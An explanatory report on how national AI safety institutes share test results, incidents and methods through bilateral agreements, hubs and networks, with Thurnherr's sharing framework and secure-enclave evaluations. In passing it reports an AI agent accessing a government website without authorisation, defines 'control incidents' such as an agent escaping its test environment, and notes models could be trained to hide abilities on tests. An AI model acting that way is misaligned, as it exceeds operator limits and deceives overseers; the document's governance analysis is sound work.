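# How national AI safety institutes share information: central hubs, bilateral links and multilateral networks

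## What do AI safety institutes do, and what do they have to share?

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, when Britain hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Japan and Singapore followed early in 2024, Canada and South Korea announced plans soon after, and the European Union gave much of the same work to its new AI Office. Nine countries and the EU make up the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which was formed in 2024.

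The AI models that safety institutes test come from a few companies and are used all over the world. If one institute finds a simple trick that gets past a model's safeguards, the trick probably works wherever the model is available, so other governments would want to know about it. Whether they find out depends on which institutes had access to the model, what those institutes are allowed to share, and what channels exist between them.

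*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the idea to a "Foundation Model Taskforce" that the British government announced in April 2023. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November, and was renamed the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2025. Companies and a few nonprofit groups had begun testing models for dangerous abilities in late 2022 and early 2023, but governments had few staff who could repeat such a test or judge its result.

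An institute's basic product is an evaluation, a set of tasks that shows what a model can do and how it behaves. UK AISI's early evaluations tested whether models could help with cyberattacks, whether they had expert knowledge of chemistry and biology that could be used for harm, and whether they could carry out long sequences of actions without a human. They also covered "jailbreaks", the tricks users try to get round a model's safeguards.

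### A tester, a standards body and a regulator

The institutes differ more than their shared name suggests. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a think tank's review of official statements, lists nine functions an institute may have. Most of the network's members planned to focus on seven of these, including research, building and running tests, and publishing guidelines. Only the EU body would also investigate breaches of the law.

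UK AISI, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, comes closest to a pure testing institute. It had tested over 30 models by the time the minister Kanishka Narayan reported the figure to Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). *Artificial Intelligence: Safety* (2026), a later answer by Narayan to Parliament, describes its role as building an evidence base that informs government decisions. UK AISI cannot order a developer to fix a model or hold it back. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, wants a separate regulator that could give such orders and compel access for testing. The group rates UK AISI's technical capacity as world-class but sees no link from its findings to regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

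The American counterpart sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence" (SI). CAISI is still the more convenient name. A standards body writes down how to measure or do something, and others decide whether to follow. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft open for comment until February 2027, is a typical example. "Uplift" means the extra help an AI system gives someone attempting a task, such as a novice trying to grow a dangerous microbe.

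CAISI also tests models. It had done more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It is also the office that AI companies contact first when they want to arrange a test with the US government.

ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) that CAISI had no permanent leader in early November 2026 and had stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress had begun to ask why it no longer published reports on how safely particular systems performed. The draft on uplift came out sixteen days after the ABC News story, so CAISI evidently still publishes methods, but a foreign institute that wants its findings about a particular model now needs a private channel.

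As Araujo and colleagues described it in 2024, the EU AI Office both evaluates general-purpose models and enforces the AI Act, the EU's law on AI. It also has a safety unit and represents the EU among the institutes. The Act tasked it with developing codes of practice on how developers of the most capable models should assess, manage and report serious risks. Because a regulator that learns of a flaw may have to act on it, developers and any institute that holds their secrets have some reason to be more guarded with the AI Office than with UK AISI.

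The institutes also differ in funding and staff. ABC News put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. Japan's institute announced at the outset that it would do no research and development, and planned to use evaluations from abroad. An institute of this kind depends on information from other institutes to do its work.

### Who sees a model before release

Anyone can test a released model to some degree. An institute can open a customer account, or download the model if the developer has published its trained parameters (an "open-weight" model). Before release, only the developer can supply the model. The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that UK AISI gets unreleased models under voluntary agreements. CAISI has its own agreements with companies including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

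Araujo and colleagues suggest that companies agree to testing because they could face stricter enforcement if they refuse. NIST also presents the tests as a way for developers to improve their products.

Besides early access, these agreements can give an institute versions of a model with reduced or removed safeguards. Developers frequently provide these to CAISI so that evaluators can see what the model can do without those restrictions. An institute without such an agreement cannot repeat the test on a closed model even after release, because the public version still has its safeguards. The gap between institutes is much narrower for open-weight models, many of the best of which are Chinese, because any institute with enough computing power and skill can examine them.

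Most developers that have agreements with the institutes are American. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its owner is in California. This gives the US government a say over what all the other governments see, and it used that influence in 2026. In June a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had been among "only a handful of organisations" with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that an executive order of the same month provided for a voluntary preview of the most advanced models for the US government, ahead of any other partner. In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026).

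British access to American models then shrank. In a September letter quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, UK AISI wrote that no organisation outside the United States had Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited a Politico report that the White House had asked both firms to keep their new models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. By 11 October the administration had reportedly dropped the request, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day Narayan announced that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about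 the permanence of any outcome".

Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, so the size of the interruption is uncertain. But NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* calls UK AISI the best-funded government agency doing this kind of testing. If its early access can depend on a request from officials in Washington, smaller institutes can hardly expect more secure access. Much of what they learn about unreleased models will have to come from the two or three institutes that have seen them.

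### What there is to pass on

Test methods and tools are the most concrete kind of information institutes can share. UK AISI has published Inspect, a software framework for running evaluations, and Singapore has a toolkit called Project Moonshot. An institute that receives a test can run it on any model it can access and compare its scores with other institutes' results. It can also find mistakes in the method, which helps the sender. None of this requires access to an unreleased model, so methods are useful even to institutes that have never been given such access by a developer.

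Test results describe a particular model, and their value depends heavily on timing. Suppose a pre-deployment evaluation (a test before the developer releases the model) shows that a model can find and exploit flaws in widely used software. A government that learns this three weeks before release can warn the operators of its power grid and hospitals and get their software fixed sooner. Learning it three weeks after release still helps, but by then attackers have had the model for as long as defenders have. Results that arrive after release are suited to less urgent work, such as checking the recipient's own findings or advising ministries on which systems to buy.

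One published result of this slower kind comes from the AI Security Institute, which compared the hacking abilities of open-weight and closed models. It found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been 6 to 10 months. A recipient that also has an early result on a closed model can use this lag to estimate roughly when a similar ability will be free to download. If a closed model shows a worrying ability today, that may happen within about half a year.

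That estimate is a small risk forecast, and institutes also produce larger ones. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the length of some cyber tasks that AI systems can complete without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months, which would be an eightfold increase in two years. A recipient could use such a figure to decide when its cyber defences need to be ready or how many testers to hire. It would benefit from asking for the underlying measurements too, because a growth rate goes out of date when progress speeds up, and the recipient can calculate a new one from the raw data.

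Unlike the rest, incident reports come from events rather than tests. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, and a near miss is one in which it almost did. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which CAISI wrote with the US National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, defines a narrower category called "control incidents". In these, an AI agent, meaning a system that acts by itself in pursuit of a goal, takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the limits its operator set.

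That definition does not require harm to an outsider. An agent that escapes its test environment counts as a control incident even if it causes no harm. If a chatbot helps a fraudster empty someone's bank account, that is not a control incident, because the chatbot was following the fraudster's instructions. Two institutes that shared incident counts without checking their definitions could be counting different things.

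The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the three agencies ask developers to voluntarily share control incidents and near misses with CAISI and the NSA. Such reports would also be useful to other countries. The Tribune mentions a case from earlier in 2026 in which an OpenAI agent obtained information from an Australian government website without authorisation. An institute that received the details of such a case could ask its own government to check government websites for the same weakness and server logs for the same pattern of visits. It could also add the scenario to its tests. Reports of near misses are just as useful for this, and they let institutes learn from a problem before anyone is hurt.

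### Three ways to pass on a finding

In a hypothetical example, institute A discovers that a popular model will explain how to break into a common make of office router if the user splits the request into five innocent-looking questions, and it wants to tell institutes B, C and D.

With bilateral links, A uses a separate channel to each institute, usually under a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement that generally creates no legal duties. If A has such agreements with B and C but not with D, it sends the finding twice, perhaps on different terms. B may brief its ministry, for example, while C may use the finding only in its own testing. D doesn't receive it unless A makes an arrangement with D, or B or C passes it on with A's consent. Connecting every pair directly takes six links for four institutes and *n*(*n* − 1)/2 for *n* institutes, or 45 for the ten members of the Network.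 The UK and US institutes signed one such bilateral agreement in April 2024. The AI Security Institute lists joint tests, shared research, shared model access and staff exchanges among the agreement's aims.

With a hub, A sends the finding once to a central body, which passes it on to B, C and D. This takes four links if the hub is a new organisation and three if it is one of the four institutes. Either way, what D receives, and when, depends on the hub as well as on A.

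In a multilateral design, the four institutes agree on one set of rules for the whole group. A shares the finding with the others under those rules, so B, C and D may all use it in the same ways. A can send it to them directly or through a hub. An arrangement can be both multilateral and a hub, because "multilateral" refers to the terms on which information is shared and "hub" to the route it takes. A hub can also exist without common terms, if each institute has its own agreement with the centre.

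In practice, institutes combine these designs. UK AISI shares best practice through both the Network and its bilateral partnerships, according to DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* (2026).

A central office is a hub only if the institutes' information has to pass through it. A secretariat, the permanent staff that does a network's administrative work, may only set dates, circulate agendas and keep minutes. *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop whose participants suggested that a network might coordinate the institutes' evaluations and standards work across borders. That could include agreeing on who tests what, which doesn't require any test result to pass through a central office. One way to tell the two roles apart is to ask what would happen if the office closed for a month. If A could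 still send its router finding to the others and only the next meeting would be delayed, the office is coordinating. It is a hub, whatever its official title, if the finding would sit unread in its inbox while B, C and D waited. The same staff may do both jobs, so an office can be a hub for some kinds of information and not for others.

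## Which findings can be shared, and with whom?

Unlike institute A in the router example, real institutes often can't choose freely who receives their findings. A finding may reveal a developer's trade secrets or help an attacker, and someone else may have the right to decide who sees it.

### Why an institute holds a finding back

A developer that gives an institute access to an unreleased model also reveals information its competitors would want, such as what the model does well and roughly when it will come out. If those details reached other countries, the developer could stop providing access. UK AISI and CAISI rely on voluntary agreements and could not force it to resume. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?*, adds that an institute in this position may not know what information to ask for.

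Governments also worry that leaks would help rival states and criminals. The most damaging leak would be of a model's weights (its trained parameters), which would let a rival run the model. Test results are less obviously dangerous, but Thurnherr argues that they could steer competitors or attackers towards research they had not thought promising. If an institute reports that a model is surprisingly good at attacking water pumps, it alerts criminals as well as water companies.

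Test methods can more directly help someone who wants to misuse a model. To find out the worst a model can do, testers have to get past its refusals and give it good tools and instructions, and someone planning a real attack could follow the same steps. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public summary of two years of testing, leaves out the details of high-risk tasks. The institute says this is to prevent misuse.

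Institutes want to keep their tests away from developers too. A model that has seen the questions during training can score well without being any safer, and a developer could train a model to hide an ability on those questions. The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) gives the risk of manipulation as the reason for keeping methods confidential. Xu and colleagues found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of the 31 models they examined (cited in Trask, Messing and colleagues, *Double Blind Evals*, 2026). Every extra copy of a private test is another way for its questions to reach a training set, so an institute has some reason not to share one even with a foreign partner it trusts completely.

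### Thurnherr's two questions

In the *Mission Statement* of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, members planned to share the most relevant research results "as appropriate", which left each member to judge what was appropriate. In IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo recommended that members identify the kinds of information they should share and set up ways to share it. Thurnherr's framework is a tentative attempt to identify those kinds of information, written for the UK and US institutes because they had the closest contact with the leading developers.

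The framework starts with a piece of information that seems worth sharing. Sharing might bring the members closer to agreement about risks, make them trust the sender more, or save them from repeating work. Thurnherr then asks two questions about it:

1. Does it potentially include sensitive or proprietary information?
2. Could it advance research on AI capabilities, or increase national security risks, if it leaked?

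The answer to each question can be "no", "unclear" or "yes". If both answers are "no", the institute shares the information with the Network by default. If either is "yes", it withholds the information from the Network for now but may give it to a trusted ally bilaterally. If at least one is "unclear" and neither is "yes", the institute decides case by case according to its own country's priorities.

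| Class | Kinds of information that Thurnherr places in it |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons about running an institute, including strategy and research agendas; evaluation standards; risk management standards; evaluation software; definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | Preliminary safety and evaluation research; risk estimates and capability forecasts; detailed test methods; results of tests done after release; results of pre-deployment tests, if passed on after release |
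| Withhold from the Network, perhaps share bilaterally | Results of pre-deployment tests, if passed on before release; access to unreleased models; weights, private training data and other proprietary details; detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

The share-by-default class is similar to what the Network's members already exchange. In December 2025, CAISI hosted them in San Diego to discuss best practices in automated evaluation, and companies also took part (NIST, 2026). A discussion of that kind doesn't put anyone's secrets at risk.

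Thurnherr concedes that the categories are too broad and that finer ones would leave fewer answers "unclear". For example, two of UK AISI's results fall into the same category in the table but need very different levels of care. In one early test, the institute told a model about a teenager who liked French and history and asked for career advice. The model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time if the parents were affluent and 13% of the time if they were less affluent. The institute published that result, which would hardly help an attacker. The other result, on how well a released model breaks into computer networks, needs much more care.

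A harder problem is that benefits count only at the start. Once information has passed as worth sharing, a single "yes" keeps it from the Network, however useful it would be. The router finding, for example, contains no trade secret, but a leak would help hackers, so the answer to the second question is "yes" and A should withhold it. Yet the trick already works for anyone who stumbles on it, and B, C and D can't protect people until they know about it. Under the table, A would consider the finding case by case, since it is probably closest to a detailed test method. The table seems to allow for judgement, which the two questions do not, and it is the better guide for urgent warnings.

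The framework also depends on a clear release date, and developers no longer always provide one. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations. UK AISI tested the model's hacking ability and published the result that month. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The model was still unreleased for most of the world, so a strict reading of the framework would have ruled out sharing the result with the Network, let alone the public. Publication was useful to governments without access to the model. The Decoder reported at the time that Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, had received explanations from Anthropic but had not been able to test it.

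Thurnherr also warned that the UK and US institutes might lose their information advantage, and that the framework would then need to change. This partly happened in September 2026, when UK AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1. An institute that expects to need help from others has more reason to share than one that always sees models first. The framework also omits some drawbacks of sharing, including the staff time it takes and the risk that institutes copy one another's methods so closely that they all miss the same problems.

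### Control after the finding has left

An institute that decides to share information must also decide what the recipient may do with it. Under originator control, the recipient may pass it on only with the consent of whoever supplied it. American intelligence agencies mark such material ORCON. A rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) forbids an agency that requests CIA information from passing it outside the agency without the CIA's permission. Originators are more willing to share on these terms because they keep a veto over every later recipient. But the recipient has to make a new request each time, which causes delay, especially when a hub has to make the request on behalf of several members.

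Governments also classify information according to the damage its disclosure could do, and by law only people with the right clearance and a need to know may see it. CAISI's public mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, but its May 2026 agreements with developers also support testing in classified settings. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that evaluators from several US agencies can take part, but mentions no arrangement for institutes abroad. A foreign institute needs American approval to receive a classified finding, as well as cleared staff and secure systems. Countries in the Five Eyes intelligence partnership already have such staff and systems, while other members of the Network may have to arrange them first.

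Handling labels are a lighter tool. The best known come from FIRST, an international association of teams that respond to cyberattacks. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* has four:

- TLP:RED is for the individual recipients only. If A sends B's director the router finding under this label, the director can't tell the rest of the staff.
- TLP:AMBER allows sharing within the recipient's organisation and with its clients, where they need to know. For a team with national responsibilities, "clients" includes the bodies it serves, so B could warn a telephone company. A stricter version, TLP:AMBER+STRICT, keeps the information inside the organisation.
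- TLP:GREEN allows sharing within a community but not through public channels.
- TLP:CLEAR allows sharing with anyone.

The system includes originator control, since a recipient must get explicit permission from the source to share information more widely than its label allows. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, adopted the current version in November 2022, according to its *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Definitions and Usage*. AI safety institutes could use the labels with little change, but they would have to define "community". Otherwise, TLP:GREEN refers to the cybersecurity and defence community, which is much larger than the Network and leaves out many people who work on AI.

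The labels have no legal force of their own. FIRST says that they are not a formal classification scheme and are not meant to affect freedom of information laws. A government institute that receives a TLP:AMBER finding might therefore have to release it to a journalist, unless an exemption in its country's law applies.

### Following one result through four hands

Suppose an American developer gives UK AISI a model three weeks before release. UK AISI finds that the model can break into a control system used in power stations. It wants to tell Singapore's institute, which would want to warn the local power company. Assume that UK AISI's agreement with the developer includes originator control and that it labels the result TLP:AMBER+STRICT.

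1. **The developer gives UK AISI the model.** The developer has to consent, and in practice the US government may have to as well. When the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models in September 2026, a senior official told Politico that this was its policy for every new frontier model, according to Kelly's report for ITPro. That was a request, but in June Washington had gone further and imposed export restrictions on Mythos 5, and Anthropic needed US approval to restore even some access, as Fortune (2026) reported.

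2. **UK AISI briefs the British government.** The developer's agreement would normally allow for this, since informing the government is the institute's job. Until December 2025 UK AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. British officials may decide at this point to classify the result.

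3. **UK AISI tells Singapore's institute.** The developer has to consent again, because the result describes its unreleased model. If British officials have classified the result, they must approve its release to Singapore. American officials must also agree if the result includes material from CAISI that came with originator control, or if they made their own consent a condition of access to the model.

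4. **Singapore's institute warns the power company.** The label keeps the result inside Singapore's institute, so it has to ask UK AISI, and UK AISI has to ask the developer. Any government that attached conditions earlier may need to answer too.

The warning therefore needs at least two rounds of consent after UK AISI makes its discovery, and these take up part of the three weeks. The parties could avoid most of this wait by settling the terms in advance. The developer could agree that UK AISI may pass urgent security findings to named institutes under TLP:AMBER, which would let Singapore's institute warn the power company without asking anyone. A developer might accept that for a narrow class of warnings even if it refused for test results in general.

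### Sharing part of a finding

An institute that can't share all its findings may still be able to share something useful, most simply a summary. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines results from many models and does not compare particular developers. One chart shows that testers needed about 40 times as much expert effort to get past the biological safeguards of one model as those of another released six months earlier, but it does not name either model. A foreign institute can learn from this that stronger safeguards are possible, but it can't tell its ministries which model to avoid.

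Sharing findings after a delay preserves their detail, but recipients lose the benefit of learning them early. Thurnherr moves pre-deployment results from the withheld class to the case-by-case class once the model is released, because competitors can then observe much of its behaviour themselves. Results from versions without safeguards may stay sensitive for longer.

Institutes can share testing software even when they can't share their test questions. UK AISI says it made Inspect open source in April 2024 and released further parts of its research software in June 2026. An institute in another country can put its own private questions into Inspect and run them on any model it can access. The two institutes then know that they ran their tests in a similar way, though their scores are only comparable if the questions are similar too.

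Privacy-preserving evaluation is a newer approach that lets a developer and an institute run a test together without showing each other the model or the questions. The test runs in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer where the chip encrypts everything in memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip also produces a signed fingerprint of the software running in the enclave. Both sides check the fingerprint against the software they expected, approve the code for the test, and upload the encrypted model and questions. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whichever side they agreed on, and shuts down.

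Staff from UK AISI and Anthropic first tried this in 2024 with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops the software. They used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset as harmless stand-ins. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the other 96% of the time preparing and approving the test.

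CAISI joined this work in March 2026 through a research agreement with OpenMined. The aim, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), is to test AI systems when the data, models or test questions must stay confidential, including for national security reasons. NIST plans to use what the partners learn in voluntary standards. The announcement describes planned research and doesn't provide evidence that the method works with real secrets.

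In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced tests of its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model in an enclave. Singapore's institute used private prompts designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. AVERI, a nonprofit evaluator, ran a separate test with unused prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons. Neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

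The evaluators still had to trust Google a lot. An enclave normally protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker do not conspire against them. Here Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner, and its services signed and verified the fingerprint. Trask and colleagues add that the model needed some proprietary code that the evaluators could not fully inspect, which AVERI knew and accepted. The test also ran on a single graphics chip, while the largest models need many. As in 2024, the slowest steps were the ones done by people, this time legal agreements and code review.

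Even so, the Singapore test gives smaller institutes an alternative to waiting for results from London or Washington. They can run their own test on a closed model and keep the test questions private. They still need the developer's agreement, and sharing the score raises the same consent issues as sharing any other result. Enclaves are also better suited to scores than to warnings, because a power company, for example, can't fix a weakness without a description of it.

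*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes the more ambitious step of building such protections into AI hardware. The devices would prove that a test had run on the right model and reveal only the final result to each side, but institutes can't use them yet.

Enclaves can also combine statistics. The Government Digital Service (GDS, 2025) describes a British pilot of data sharing between countries in which an enclave added up totals from two sites without showing either site the other's raw numbers. The system then added a little random noise to each total, to hide the contribution of any one record, and suppressed every result below five. Institutes could count common AI incidents this way, but the most serious incidents are rare, and suppressing results below five would hide most of them.

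## What do agreements between two institutes provide?

A bilateral agreement usually provides the channel through which an institute shares a finding once it has permission. The two governments name their institutes, list the subjects they will cooperate on and leave the details to the staff. At least nine pairs of Network members have published such an agreement or a description of one. The UK has agreements with the US, Canada, Australia and Singapore. Canada also has agreements with Australia and South Korea, the US with Japan and South Korea, and Singapore with the EU.

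These agreements are mostly statements of intent, usually worded with verbs like "intend", "aim" and "explore". Digital Watch's *Alliance science pact lifts US–Korea cooperation on AI, quantum, 6G, and space* describes the American deal with South Korea as non-binding. The EU and Singapore call theirs an "administrative arrangement". If institute A had such an agreement with B and still did not share its router trick, B could complain but could hardly go to court. The agreement does give B a contact at A who expects its calls, and both sides know that their governments approve of the cooperation.

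### The UK–US agreement and its joint tests

The oldest of the nine agreements, between the British and American institutes, dates from 1 April 2024. According to the official summary in the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, do research together, explore staff exchanges and run at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model. They also intended to share information "across the breadth of their activities", in line with national laws and contracts.

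The mention of contracts limits the memorandum's other provisions. If UK AISI's agreement with a developer keeps the results within the British government, the memorandum does not override it. The announcements at the time suggested broader cooperation. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* said the institutes would "work seamlessly with each other", and the UK AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* included shared access to models. The official summary does not list shared access, perhaps because the models belonged to companies that were not parties to the memorandum.

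By the end of 2024, the US and UK institutes had tested two models before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They examined both models' abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and also tried to get past Claude's safeguards. The two teams ran separate but complementary tests. On hacking, for example, the US team gave Claude public challenges, while the UK team used a set that included many private ones. The teams could compare conclusions without handing over their private questions.

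The institutes published their report on Claude in November 2024, four weeks after Anthropic released the model. Their report on o1 followed in December, two weeks after that model's release. These reports are the clearest public evidence that a bilateral agreement has led to joint work on unreleased models. The institutes compared the models' scores with those of older models, but did not disclose what their teams told each other in private or how soon. Other governments learned the results only after the models were released.

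In 2025, both institutes also tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a system that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI looked for security flaws that would let an attacker take control of the agent, and UK AISI tried to get past its safeguards against biological misuse. In September of that year, OpenAI described the work as a collaboration with each institute. Dividing the testing this way saves effort, but each institute could have done its part without seeing the other's results.

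The terms of the partnership changed in the same month, when President Trump and Prime Minister Keir Starmer signed a "Technology Prosperity Deal" covering AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) states that the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership between CAISI and UK AISI, with exchanges of best practice in metrology, the science of measurement. This emphasis suits a standards body but is narrower than the 2024 plan to share information about all the institutes' work.

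Verdict reported that ministers would set up a working group within six months, and that yearly reviews would start once the memorandum took effect. In December 2025 news organisations reported that Washington had suspended the deal because of wider disagreements over trade. The institutes' staff could still talk to each other, since they had never legally needed the non-binding memorandum to do so. But the suspension tied an arrangement between two groups of testers to disputes over issues such as food standards and digital taxes.

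### How the other agreements compare

The other agreements cover similar subjects but differ in detail. The table compares seven of the nine, using the official descriptions.

| Pair | Date | Information to share | Joint testing | Staff exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK–US | April 2024, refocused September 2025 | All the institutes' activities, subject to laws and contracts | At least one test of a public model | To be explored |
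| UK–Canada | May 2024, renewed October 2026 | Capabilities, risks and evaluation methods, with Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports | Coordinated evaluations to be explored | To be explored |
| UK–Australia | May 2026 | Capabilities, risks, research findings and best practice in testing | Joint research on how to test | Possible |
| UK–Singapore | November 2024 | Knowledge about safe development and use | Joint development of testing frameworks | Not mentioned |
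| EU–Singapore | November 2024 | Technology, governance, tools and evaluations | Assessments of general-purpose models | Not mentioned |
| Australia–Canada | Before Australia's institute opened | Technologies, risks, methods, tools and evaluations | Joint research on reducing risks | Not mentioned |
| Canada–South Korea | July 2026 | Technologies, risks, methods, tools and evaluations | Joint work on testing tools and methods | Not mentioned |

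The largest gap in these agreements is incident reporting. All seven cover risks or safety in general terms, but none of the descriptions includes a duty to report an incident, a deadline for doing so or a named contact point. If an AI agent broke into a Korean government website, for example, South Korea's institute could tell Canada's under their agreement, but the published terms would not oblige it to do so immediately. The two would probably discuss the incident at one of their regular consultations.

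Most of the descriptions are also vague about confidentiality. *New Singapore-UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* (2024), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, is an exception because it mentions plans for frameworks on information sharing and intellectual property rights. Such frameworks could settle in advance who owns a test that both institutes helped write, or whether Singapore may show a British result to a local company.

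Singapore's arrangement with the EU seems more open. The ministry's *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety* (2024) says that exchanges may also include universities, think tanks and companies. These broader exchanges help improve test methods, but a developer would not want its trade secrets shared so widely.

Canada's agreements with Australia and South Korea list almost the same kinds of information. The Australian Government describes an exchange on "AI technologies, risks, methods, tools and evaluations", and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026) uses nearly identical words. If Canada also gave all its partners the same terms on confidentiality and onward sharing, its separate agreements would start to work like a multilateral one. The published lists don't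 cover those terms, and Australia would still need South Korea's consent to see a Korean finding that Canada held under originator control.

The two American agreements missing from the table are part of larger deals signed in October 2025. The White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025) says that the deal with Japan will "refocus" the partnership between CAISI and Japan's institute, and lists the partnership alongside AI exports, biotechnology, 6G and fusion energy. Under the deal with South Korea, the two countries' institutes work together on measurement and standards, according to Digital Watch. MeriTalk's *US Signs Tech Prosperity Deals With Japan, South Korea* also reports that they will work to align global standards. Common measurements would let one institute understand another's results, but do not guarantee that the institutes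 will share those results.

### Five Eyes channels

The UK–Canada agreement, which began as a research partnership, is the most specific about sensitive material. In the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024), the two countries promised to lend each other staff temporarily and to share computing power. UK AISI would give Canada's planned institute part of its priority access to a British national computing facility for their joint research. The two governments also hoped to negotiate a fuller memorandum.

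Canada and the UK renewed their partnership on 13 October 2026, when Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, visited London, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the countries promise regular exchanges on AI capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods, and say they will use "appropriate Five Eyes channels" for "sensitive reporting". The members of Five Eyes are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US.

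These channels have the advantage of already existing. If British officials classified the power-station finding from the earlier example, Canada could receive it through them. Singapore would first need a separate arrangement, which would be hard to negotiate with only three weeks left before a model's release.

Using an intelligence channel also has drawbacks. A Canadian utility's engineers may not have security clearance, so someone has to write an unclassified version of the report before they can fix anything. The report may also go first to an intelligence agency, which would have to recognise its importance and pass it to the AI safety institute. Only four of the Network's ten members belong to Five Eyes, so members such as France, Japan and the EU could miss a sensitive AI finding that went to New Zealand, which belongs to Five Eyes but not to the Network.

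The Five Eyes countries have also cooperated publicly on AI. The Cabinet Office refers to a joint call in June 2026 for organisations to act on cyber risks from AI, and the Home Office's *Five Country Ministerial Communiqué 2026* (2026) has a section on AI and national security. These documents show that the five governments discuss the subject together, but they don't show that the institutes have shared particular test results.

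### What have the institutes actually exchanged?

The joint reports on Claude and o1 are unusual because they document completed work. For most other pairs of institutes, the public evidence consists of announcements of plans, some of which have moved slowly. In May 2024 the UK and Canada said they would put measures in place for secondments, and in October 2026 that they would explore staff exchanges. A few people may have moved between the institutes in the meantime, but the new wording does not suggest an established programme.

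Australia's agreements came even earlier in the life of its institute. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) describes the institute as "currently being established" when Australia signed with the UK that May. Its staff could learn from UK AISI straight away but would have had few results to offer in return. DSIT said the two institutes would track how AI could be used in cyberattacks and in defence against them, which UK AISI had already been testing for years.

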